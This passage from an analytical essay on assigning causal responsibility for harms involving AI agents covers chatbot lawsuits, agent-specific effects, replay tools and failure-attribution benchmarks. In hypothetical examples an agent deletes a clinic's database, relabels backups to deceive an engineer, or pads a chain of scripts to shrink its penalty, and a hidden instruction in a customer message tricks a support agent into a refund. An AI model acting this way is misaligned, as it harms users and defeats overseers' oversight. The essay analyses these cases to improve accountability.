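In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company answered that Adam's own misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product had directly and proximately caused or contributed to the harm. It added that its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide. But a company that writes such a rule has arguably foreseen that people will break it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as it was programmed to act.

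Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and hers in a California state court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused his. The ruling is procedural, but it implies that the two deaths may need separate causal findings, even though the same conversations preceded both.

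A stranger's deliberate crime gives the defendant a stronger argument for a superseding cause. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in the accused gunman's conversations or was never properly designed to recognize the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a free and deliberate shooting would break the chain. Under the scope-of-risk test, it would not break the chain if the chatbot's design was careless because of the danger of helping a violent user. Leaving the decorator's door unlocked was likewise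 careless because of the danger of thieves.

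## Measuring the share of an effect that runs through others

Turner's comparisons tried to remove other people's responses from an agent's effects. A designer could instead measure how much of the effect runs through those responses. Suppose the firm has added automatic recovery, which usually brings back a deleted table without help. But engineers who notice a deletion tend to step in, and sometimes restore an old backup over the recovered table. The chance that the clinic loses its bookings on a given night is then:

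| | Engineer acts as though nothing had been deleted | Engineer acts as though the table had been deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the table alone | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Agent deletes the table | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The firm can observe the 0.02 and the 0.30 directly. The other two numbers combine what the agent does in one world with how the engineer responds in another.

The deletion raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.30, a total effect of 0.28. If the engineer carries on as though nothing had happened, the deletion still raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.12, because automatic recovery sometimes fails. This increase of 0.10 is the direct effect, which bypasses the engineer. The remaining 0.18 runs through the engineer and is an example of a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths in a causal graph.

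The split depends on which change comes first. If we start from the top left of the table and change the agent's act first, the deletion accounts for 0.10 and the engineer's response for 0.18. If we change the response first, it accounts for 0.13 and the deletion for 0.15. Both orders total 0.28, but the splits differ because the deletion and the response do more damage together than the 0.23 we get by adding their separate effects. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 0.155 to the engineer's response and 0.125 to the direct route.

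Both orders are sensible, but they measure different quantities. The 0.18 is how much risk the firm would remove after a real deletion if it could stop the engineer from reacting. The 0.13 is how much risk a false report of a deletion would add. The average of the two is not an exact measure of either quantity.

### Agent-specific effects

The calculation gets harder when several agents act repeatedly and respond to one another. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the patient dies, and a simulation shows that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This doesn't prove that E is the better treatment, because the clinician might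 have overridden E and given something else that worked.

One way to try to isolate the clinician's part is to measure a path-specific effect. The clinician sees the AI recommend E, but the patient's condition develops as though the AI had recommended C, and the AI repeats its actual later recommendations. This measure fails for a clinician who ignores the AI and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. Because E can't change the patient's condition in this setup, the clinician never acts differently, and the effect is always zero. If E can change the patient's condition, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

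An agent-specific effect is the part of an act's effect on an outcome that travels through the responses of other named agents. Calculating it takes three imagined worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, and everyone responds as they naturally would. If C is what the AI really recommended, this is the actual course of events.
3. The AI recommends C and later acts as it did in world 2, but the clinician does whatever he did in world 1.

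If N is the set of named agents, here just the clinician, and y is the outcome, the effect is

ASE(N) = P₃(y) − P₂(y)

where the subscripts refer to the worlds. The clinician in world 1 responds to everything that E changes, including the patient's condition and the AI's later advice. World 3 then keeps only his actions, so any difference from world 2 must come through him.

For a case that has already happened, the simulation also has to reproduce the chance factors in that case. The algorithm samples values for these factors that are consistent with the record, runs each world with the same values, and averages the results over many samples.

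In the clinic, the formula gives either of the earlier answers, depending on the starting point. A designer who starts from an idle agent and asks what a deletion would add through the engineer gets 0.15 − 0.02, or 0.13. An investigator who starts from a deletion and asks what leaving the table alone would have changed through the engineer gets 0.12 − 0.30, a reduction of 0.18. (This ignores what the record of a particular night would add.)

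Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a sepsis simulator. They collected 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of clinician trust in the AI, and found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with trust at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would often have credited the AI's better recommendation with an effect that came through the clinician's later actions.

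The average effect through the clinician fell as his trust in the AI rose and reached zero, as it should, when he always followed the AI. The path-specific measure had a weaker trend and stayed positive even then.

### Separating agents from the environment

An act can also change an outcome without changing what anyone does later, for example by curing the patient. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an alternative act into two parts. One part runs through all later actions, including those of the agent that acted, and the other runs through the environment.

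Measuring both parts from the actual world doesn't work. For an investigator who starts from the deletion, changing only the engineer's response lowers the risk by 0.18, and changing only the agent's act lowers it by 0.15. Together that makes 0.33, but the total effect is only 0.28. The remedy is to measure the environment's part from the other end:

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment

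The reverse effect is the change from the alternative world that would result if everyone kept their new responses but the environment had developed from the original act. In the clinic, the deletion happens but the engineer acts as though it hadn't, which raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.12. The formula then gives −0.18 − 0.10 = −0.28. Judea Pearl used the same reversal in 2001 to divide an effect into direct and indirect parts. The reversal makes the parts add up by fixing one order of comparison, but the opposite order would still give different parts.

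In one simulated case, a clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. If he had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had about a 0.82 probability of success. Of this, 0.374 runs through what the clinician and the AI would have done later, and 0.446 runs through the patient's condition.

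The next step divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. Their separate agent-specific effects needn't add up to the joint effect, because one may matter only if the other also responds. The Shapley value solves this. Agent j's share is:

φⱼ = Σ w(S) · [ASE(S ∪ {j}) − ASE(S)]

The sum is over every group S that excludes agent j, and w(S) is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. In a second sepsis experiment, with 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions, the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95 per cent.

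Triantafyllou and colleagues instead divide the environment's part among the later states, giving each a share proportional to how much knowing the chance factors at that step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the ventilation case, nearly all of the environment's part goes to the patient's condition at step 13. An investigator can use the shares to decide which moment to reconstruct most carefully, but they measure each step's contribution to the uncertainty, and the damage may have happened at a different step. If nothing in the environment or the agents' choices is random, the method can't divide the environment's part.

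In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, two robots in a grid world deliver coloured objects on instructions from a planner, which is a language model. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object when the planner had told it to pick up a pink one, and the planner responded by sending the robot to the green delivery point. The planner's share of the effect was still zero, and the robot got all of the part attributed to agents, because the planner can't move anything itself. Any agent that acts only by instructing others will get a zero share, however much its instructions matter. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, the total effect was the same, but all of it ran through the robot. The shares therefore describe the route an effect takes, and reading them as shares of responsibility would excuse the planner.

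### What the numbers depend on

These methods require a known causal graph, a model of how each agent chooses, and chance factors that are independent of one another. Suppose a power cut damages the clinic's bookings and also makes the engineer rush and pick the wrong backup. If the model leaves out the power cut, these methods will attribute to the engineer some of the damage that the power cut caused.

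Even a correct graph isn't enough to measure the share. If the clinic loses its bookings on half of all nights with or without a deletion, we can't tell from the probabilities whether the deletion ever matters. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects have the same problem whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the act. Models that match all the data, even data from experiments, can imply effects of different sizes.

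Assuming noise monotonicity gives a single answer. Under this assumption, the possible values of each variable can be ranked so that a higher chance factor never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever values the other variables are held at. For the clinic, this implies that the deletion never made a difference. The assumption may be reasonable for a variable like blood pressure, but eight possible treatments have no obvious ranking. Data can't test the assumption, because every process of this type has a model that satisfies it.

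To test how much a wrong ranking of moves would matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a game in which six agents move across a graph and try to finish with two at each of three end points. Because they knew the true model, they could calculate the correct effects for 854 alternative actions. A wrong ranking could make the estimates much worse, though exactly reversing the right ranking did relatively little harm. In the sepsis simulator, the average trends stayed much the same under five other randomly chosen rankings. But an investigation concerns one case, and the estimate for that case could still be wrong.

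The agents' policies also have to stay the same across the imagined worlds. In the graph game, the estimates were still fairly good when the assumed probability of an agent moving at random was off by up to 0.05. Updating a model or retraining engineers could easily change their behaviour by more than that, and the firm would then have to measure the shares again.

Groups of language models add further difficulties. Their logs don't include a causal graph, so researchers now try to infer one from them, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that choosing which agents to keep or remove doesn't fully define what is being attributed. For example, if a planner is removed, the other agents might receive no message, an empty one or one from a different model, and the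 result could differ in each case.

### Planning with responsibility in view

The methods described so far explain an outcome after the fact. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, propose agents that consider their future responsibility when choosing what to do. For any group of agents, Mu and Najib calculate how low the other agents can bring the probability of the bad outcome if the group keeps to its strategies. They then use the Shapley value to convert these probabilities into a degree of responsibility for each agent.

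In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. The first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 even if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.6.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| first only | 0.6 |
| second only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it had a better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because the 0.12 risk that would have remained if both cars had braked is not assigned to either.

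Each agent i then chooses its strategy to maximise

expected reward − λ · Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is its degree of responsibility and λ sets how much responsibility matters. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. They prove that, for certain kinds of outcome, a computer can find one using an amount of memory that grows manageably with the size of the problem, though the time needed may still be enormous. The equilibrium they give for the two cars is doubtful, because the formulas behind it assign both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the figures above.

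Agent-specific effects assume that others respond as they really would, whereas Mu and Najib's method assumes that anyone outside the group does their best to prevent the harm. The second assumption makes sense for asking who could have prevented a crash, but it can lead an agent to take too much risk when it plans. In the original clinic story, without automatic recovery, suppose the engineer picks the wrong backup three times in ten. The agent and the engineer could each have prevented every loss, so each has a degree of 0.15. If λ is 1,000 points, the full harm of losing the bookings, the agent subtracts 150 points for a deletion whose expected harm is 300. It would therefore delete the table to free storage worth 200 points, which it would not do if it subtracted the total expected harm.

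*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains simulated self-driving cars to merge from a slip road into traffic that includes human drivers. It measures each car's responsibility by how much the car's behaviour raises the risk of the worst outcomes above the risk under a safe reference policy, rather than by dividing a fixed total among the cars. In dense traffic, the success rate was 66 per cent higher and the crash rate 56 per cent lower than the best rates among competing methods. These gains may not all come from the responsibility scores, because CARGO also changes how the cars model one another and checks each update for safety.

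### What a designer can do with the share

If we use the figure of 0.18, about 64 per cent of the added risk in the clinic with automatic recovery runs through the engineer. The firm could therefore reduce the added risk from 0.28 to 0.10 by keeping engineers away from the backups until recovery has finished. That might be cheaper than preventing every mistaken deletion. If nearly all the added risk bypassed the engineer, the firm would do better to spend the money on the recovery software.

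The share is less useful as a guide to who did wrong. Without automatic recovery, the clinic would always lose the bookings if the engineer ignored a deletion. If the engineer's response reduces that risk to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.98 and the effect through the engineer is −0.70, which is −250 per cent of the total effect. The share is negative because the engineer's response, on average, saves bookings. But when the clinic does lose them after a deletion, the engineer has usually picked the wrong backup, and that mistake is a but-for cause of the loss.

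The number also doesn't depend on why the engineer acted as he did. It would be 0.18 whether he was careless, a colleague had mislabelled the backups, or the agent had relabelled them to deceive him. But these differences matter a great deal in deciding whether his choice relieves anyone else of responsibility. A designer who always subtracted the 0.18 from the agent's penalty would, in the third case, reward the agent for deceiving the engineer.

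Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using their decomposition to adjust blame. In the ventilation case, one might reasonably have expected the clinician to predict how the drugs would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would react afterwards. They would therefore give him 73.5 per cent of the blame for his decision, leaving out the part that runs through the AI. But this reduction depends on a judgment about what he should have foreseen. If he had worked with the same AI for years, the decomposition would give the same figures, but he would have a much weaker claim to the reduction.

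## Computing actual causes from the records of AI agents

Every method so far starts from an existing causal model. The firm that runs the maintenance agent has only a log of the messages the agent received, the commands it issued and the results that came back. Anyone who wants to apply a definition of actual causation must first turn that log into a model.

Computing actual causes requires a list of events as variables, detailed enough to separate an agent's decision to delete a table from the command that carried it out. It also requires a stated outcome, preferably one that a simple rule can check, such as whether a clinic's bookings are in the database at 8 a.m. Most importantly, it requires equations or a simulator to work out what would have happened if events had gone differently, because a log records only what happened.

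Part of the simulator already exists for AI agents. One can give a language model the same messages a hundred times and count how often it deletes the table, whereas nobody can rerun the engineer's decision that morning to see how often he picks each backup.

### Replaying the agent

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents an open-source tool that does this. It treats a run as a structural model with three variables at each step k:

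- sₖ is everything the language model has in front of it, including its instructions and the messages so far.
- aₖ is the action, which the model draws at random with probabilities that depend on sₖ.
- oₖ is the result that a software tool returns.

The user supplies a function that gives the whole run an outcome score, y, between 0 and 1.

One can intervene at a step in five ways: redraw the action from the same model, force a chosen action, replace the tool's result, edit the earlier messages, or switch to a different model from that step on. The agent then makes every later decision afresh. Because those decisions are random, Shah's program runs the continuation many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

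To score step k, Shah's attribution method keeps the earlier steps as they were, redraws step k, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with the real run. The difficulty is that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it.

Suppose the agent first writes a line in its log and then decides whether to delete the bookings table. The log line has no influence on anything. The agent deletes the table on 30 per cent of such nights, and this was one of them. If we count the deletion itself as the bad outcome, the scores are:

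| Step redrawn | Chance of deletion | Change from the real run |
|---|---|---|
| Log line | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Decision to delete | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The log line appears to matter as much as the decision, because redrawing it makes the agent decide again. In a longer run, every irrelevant step before the decision would get the same score.

Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. Here that is the decision to delete. If the agent wrote a report afterwards, redrawing the report would leave the table deleted, so the report's effect would be zero. In Shah's own example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction that tricks a support agent into issuing a refund. The rule picks the step where the agent decided on the refund, not the later step where it called the refund tool.

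A rule that picks one step as the cause can't describe a failure that happens only when two steps go wrong. For such cases Shah uses the Shapley value, computed by holding groups of steps at their actual actions and resampling the rest. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91.

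Redrawing compares the agent's act with what the agent tends to do, while the but-for test compares it with some alternative act. An agent that deletes the table every time gets a score of zero, because redrawing its action always produces the same deletion. To see the deletion's effect, one has to force a different action.

Redrawing a step fails in cases of preemption, as the but-for test does. If the replay includes the midnight clean-up script, every step scores zero for the loss of the bookings, because they are lost whichever step is redrawn. An investigator could hold the script's result fixed, since replacing a result is one of the five interventions, but Shah's single-step method doesn't include a search for facts to hold fixed.

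### Reusing the same chance draws

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) keeps Shah's interventions but reuses the real run's chance draws for every random decision that follows, a technique known as common random numbers. In the example above, redrawing the log line leaves the draw behind the deletion unchanged. The agent deletes the table again, so the log line's effect is exactly zero.

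Mahale compares the two methods on a chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 affect nothing. Step 1 looks something up, and is equally likely to return 0 or 1. Step 3 is a tool call that copies step 1 nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

y = ½a₁ + ½a₃

In the real run, steps 1 and 3 both had the value 1, so y was 1. The effects of redrawing each step are:

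| Step | Later steps redrawn | Later chance draws reused |
|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1, lookup | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that the ties in the middle column occur on every run of this chain, so more simulation wouldn't break them. Shah's rule avoids the irrelevant steps and picks the tool call in all 60 simulated runs. Under Mahale's method, the lookup has the largest effect in 52 of them.

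Mahale doesn't treat this as an error by either method. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while reusing the draws finds the step whose own action made the most difference. The first can help an investigator decide where to add a confirmation, and the second what to repair. But a report that names "the cause" without specifying which of these is meant could easily mislead.

Reusing the draws can also hide the lookup's influence. On about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the lookup. With the same chance draw, it does the opposite whatever the lookup returns, so y is always ½ and the lookup's effect is exactly zero. But if one holds the tool call at its actual value, changing the lookup changes y. The effect is zero because the two routes from the lookup to the outcome cancel out. Mahale shows that this happens only when the routes have equal weight, but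 an investigator with one log can't rule that out.

Reusing chance draws is also hard with a real language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a change at an earlier step alters the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so the same random number may select a different token. The best method of linking the two runs makes them agree on a token with probability 1 − TV, where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In one of Mahale's simulations, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a TV of about 0.18, the best method gave 82 per cent agreement and sharing a random number gave 41 per cent. With a vocabulary of 100,000, sharing a random number gave as little as 0.4 per cent. The best method needs the model's probabilities from both runs.

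The evidence for both methods comes from small artificial models with known answers. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether companies' records identify the real causes of an agent's decision, but had no live system to run it on and published the plan without results. The completed tests show that the calculations work as intended, but not that they would find the right step in a real agent's log.

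### Asking a language model who failed

An approach that takes less computation is to give a language model the log and ask which agent made the mistake and at which step. The Who&When benchmark established this task in 2025. *FALAT* (2026) reports that it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and that people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Shah gives the best early accuracy at naming the step as about 14 per cent, which Mahale notes is an average over four test conditions. The figure is also dated, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-4o, generated the failed runs.

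*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step accuracy so far on Who&When, beating the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on hand-designed systems and 4.40 on automatically generated ones. The method works back from the final failure and marks where each error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then predicts, for up to four candidate steps, whether repairing that step would have prevented the failure. The method does not rerun the system to test these predictions.

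Liao and colleagues define a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and they label the earliest such step as the correct answer. This is the but-for test, so a run in which two errors were each enough to ruin the task has no decisive error, because correcting either one alone would not have prevented the failure.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, doesn't rely on human judgment. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. The inserted error is therefore always a but-for cause of the failure, so the benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises a preempting cause that fails the but-for test. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer, so a single label may be too strict.

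Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a more serious problem when they tested language models on 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent in Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 and o3 in 56.3. A simple word-counting classifier found it in all 311, even though it looked at each step separately and so couldn't check whether one step contradicted another.

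The inserted errors evidently leave traces that reveal where they are. In ALFAgent, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the error in all but one run, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7 per cent or more. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, judges not trained on the labels, fell by at most 9.

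Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced by themselves. The percentages of first errors found were:

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Classifier using another model's internal states | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

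The middle column is the most relevant to a firm investigating a real accident, because nobody planted the errors in those failures. On them, the two language models do much better than the classifiers but are still wrong nearly half the time. The sample is small, with only 55 natural failures, many from one kind of task. The overall score does not show this difference, and the ranking at the top depends on how many inserted errors the benchmark contains.

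The scoring rule also affects how a model compares with a trivial baseline. In Aegis, a third benchmark, the task is to identify all the faulty agents. Blaming every agent scores 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. When only the exact set earns credit, blaming every agent scores 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7.

So a language model's answer is a reasonable guide to which steps to replay first, but it seems much too unreliable to use for deciding which agent to penalize.

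### Two approximations of the definition

In 2024 Caleb Chuck and colleagues proposed functional actual causes to make actual causation easier to compute for agents whose records are sequences of states, such as the positions of objects around a robot. Their approach uses the fact that many variables matter only in some states. Once the bookings table is gone, for example, the midnight script has no effect on it, so the script isn't a candidate cause in that state. Their algorithm learns these patterns from observations, so the investigator doesn't have to write equations.

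The approximation replaces the search for a witness with a learned division of states. Chuck and colleagues reported that their definition gave the accepted verdicts on a set of standard examples. Their definition deliberately excludes some events that the Halpern–Pearl definition would count as causes, on the grounds that these events influence the outcome only in rare circumstances. The algorithm was more accurate than rules of thumb such as blaming whatever was nearby, but it can learn only from the kinds of state that appear in its data.

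Probabilistic Causal Impact, the sampling method that Urbaniak and colleagues applied to the bank that rejected Alice, also avoids searching for a witness. In each draw, it picks a set of suspected causes and a set of facts to hold fixed, then simulates the outcome with the suspected causes at their actual values and again with them changed. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score can be the fraction of draws in which the outcome happens with the actual values but not with the changed ones.

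The midnight script shows what this does to the verdicts. Let the suspects be the agent's deletion and the script's place on the schedule, and let SD, the script's own deletion, be the only fact one may hold fixed. There are three sets of suspects (either one or both), and SD is either held or not, which gives six equally likely draws:

| Suspects changed | SD free to change | SD held at 0 |
|---|---|---|
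| Agent's deletion | bookings lost | bookings saved |
| Script's schedule | bookings lost | bookings lost |
| Both | bookings saved | bookings saved |

The deletion is in three draws that save the bookings, so it scores 3/6, and the schedule is in two, so it scores 2/6. This ranking is right, but the schedule isn't a cause under the 2015 definition. Its score comes entirely from draws that change both suspects, a combination that AC3 rules out. If each draw changes only one suspect, the schedule's score falls to 0, as Halpern's definition requires.

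Urbaniak and colleagues argue that a preempted cause should keep a smaller share because the preemption might have failed. That is reasonable if the script had some chance of running first. But this example is deterministic, and the share depends only on how the investigator chose to sample.

Holding facts fixed is still essential. In a version of the bank where women have a 20 per cent chance of a credit check, Alice's sex scores 0.263 and her credit scores 0.199. If the method never holds the result of the credit check fixed, the scores are 0.210 and 0.240, so it wrongly ranks her credit above her sex.

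The method gave the expected ordering in all ten checks on an artificial model that included preemption and overdetermination. In a separate speed test that allowed an hour for each problem size, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to somewhere between 73 and 145. Sampling's accuracy stayed above 0.85 up to about 60 variables, though Urbaniak and colleagues elsewhere give the limit as 89. They also ran the method on a working property-valuation model, for which the correct answers are unknown.

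The method improves on exact search, but it needs a complete causal model with probabilities for every chance event. It doesn't produce that model from an agent's log.

### What the log leaves out

An investigator can hold fixed or redraw only what was recorded. The maintenance agent's log may contain its commands but nothing about the mislabelled backups or the engineer. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, TraceElephant, in which judges improved by up to 76.5 per cent when they could see each agent's full inputs and circumstances as well as its outputs. Even with a full log, the investigator can't replay the engineer, so his part needs a separate model, with all the assumptions needed to measure an effect through him.

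Companies that rent access to a language model may also be unable to replay an agent's actions exactly. Setting the model's temperature to zero should remove the randomness from its choices, but Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at this setting included 80 different versions. The answers were identical for 102 tokens and then diverged, because the calculations varied with the load on the server. Software that removes this variation exists, but a customer usually can't install it on someone else's servers. Shah's program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. If replays often differ from the original even when nothing has been changed, a small measured effect may be due to this variation alone.

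Replay can also do damage if it repeats a real deletion. Mahale proposes labelling every tool as safe or unsafe to run again, and logging any outside information the tool reads. The log would also record the order and content of each step, the model and hardware, and a key for recovering each random draw. Recording the key adds almost no overhead if designers plan for it, but they can't add it afterwards.

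This is a problem because people often discover which facts matter only after the harm. The firm may have had no reason to log the clean-up schedule until the table disappeared. Replay also comes too late to be used to penalize plans.

The law doesn't yet ensure that an AI agent's actions are recorded. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have had to investigate serious incidents since August 2026, but the requirement to build in logging doesn't apply to the main group of these systems until 2 December 2027. Even then, according to Mahale, the Act specifies the minimum that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but may delete the logs after six months. An investigation that began a year after an accident could therefore have the system's full documentation but no logs of what it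 did.

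## Reducing attribution with chain length and elapsed time

With complete records, an investigator can trace the effects of one deletion through a long chain of events. The clinic loses its bookings, so a patient misses an appointment, her infection goes untreated, she spends a week in hospital, and her employer loses a contract. The deletion may well be a but-for cause of every one of these events. If so, its degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is 1 for both the lost bookings and the lost contract, because the measure doesn't depend on how distant the outcome is. Most people would want the agent's share of responsibility to shrink at some point along the chain, and courts cut it off with rules about remoteness.

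People often confuse three ways of reducing attribution. A designer can reduce it by a fixed fraction for each link in the causal chain, multiply the estimated strengths of the links, or reduce it by a fraction for each unit of time that passes. These methods can give very different results. A bomb with a one-year timer involves few links and a long delay, while a row of a hundred dominoes has many links and falls in seconds.

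### Counting links

The chain from the deletion to the lost contract has five links. If the designer multiplies the agent's penalty by 0.9 for each link, 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the penalty remains. But each link has stages. For example, the engineer restored a backup between the deletion and the lost bookings. If the designer counts two stages in each link as separate links, the same chain has ten links, and only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the penalty remains.

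| Description of the same events | Factor for each link | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Five links | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Ten links | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Ten links, each re-estimated | 0.949 | 0.59 |

The agent's developer could therefore cut the penalty by about two fifths by writing a more detailed incident report. Changing the factor to about 0.95 restores the original answer, but the factor is then an estimate of how much influence each link passes on rather than a fixed reduction per link, and it has to change whenever the description does.

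An auditor's fixed list of variables would prevent such padding, but the agent can also lengthen the actual chain. It could have one script call a second, which calls a third, and so on until the tenth deletes the table. The scripts are perfectly reliable, so the clinic is no safer, but the agent's penalty under this rule is much smaller.

### Multiplying strengths

Multiplying works better if one measures strength in the right way. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, defends this measure of how strongly C causes E:

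η(C, E) = p(E | C) − p(E | ¬C)

Both probabilities are the ones that would hold after an intervention on C. Sprenger assumes that a measure of strength should rise with the first probability and fall with the second. He adds the requirement that if C affects E only through X, then

η(C, E) = η(C, X) · η(X, E)

He proves that the only measures satisfying both conditions are this difference and rescaled versions that rank causes in the same order. He defends the second condition by arguing that a chain shouldn't be stronger than its weakest link, that the order of weak and strong links shouldn't matter, and that a perfect link shouldn't change the chain's strength. Multiplication is the simplest operation that meets these requirements, and coefficients in linear statistical models also combine by multiplication.

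In the version of the clinic with automatic recovery, the deletion raised the risk of losing the bookings from 0.02 to 0.30, so the strength of that link is 0.28. Say that losing the bookings raises a particular patient's chance of missing her appointment from 0.05 to 0.55, a strength of 0.50. The product is 0.14. Working out her chances directly gives the same answer:

with the deletion: 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.20

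without it: 0.02 × 0.55 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.06

If the deletion affects the patient only through the bookings, her chance of missing the appointment is 0.05 plus 0.50 times the chance that the bookings are lost. Subtracting her chance without the deletion from her chance with it removes the 0.05 and leaves 0.50 × 0.28.

Ratios don't work this way. The deletion makes losing the bookings 15 times as likely, and losing them makes a missed appointment 11 times as likely, but the deletion makes a missed appointment only about 3.3 times as likely, not 165 times. Sprenger also objects that ratios don't fall when one adds an unrelated effect. A painkiller that did nothing for cholesterol would count as just as strong a cause of headache relief and lower cholesterol together as of headache relief alone.

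Sprenger's difference measure is designed not to depend on the number of steps between cause and effect, so splitting a link in two and measuring both halves doesn't change the result. The product of the link strengths along a chain is therefore the amount by which the act raises the probability of the outcome. A penalty based on expected harm already includes this amount, so a designer who multiplies by it again counts the same uncertainty twice.

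For example, suppose a chain has five links, each of which happens with probability 0.9 if the previous one happened and never otherwise. The final harm counts as 1,000 points, so the expected harm is about 590. If the designer waits for the harm to happen and then penalizes the agent for only 59 per cent of it, the agent loses 590 points with probability 0.59, or about 350 on average. It would therefore accept the plan for a gain of 400 points, even though the expected harm is about 590.

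The measure is also a poor guide for an investigator, because the investigator already knows that every link held. Sprenger leaves open whether it suits questions of actual causation and responsibility. In one of his examples, an assassin poisons the king's wine while a second assassin waits to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The poison has a causal strength close to 0 because the king would have died anyway. The midnight clean-up script would reduce the strength of the agent's deletion in the same way. The alternative measure p(E | C) gives the poison a strength of nearly 1, but its values don't multiply along a chain.

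### When the links don't join up

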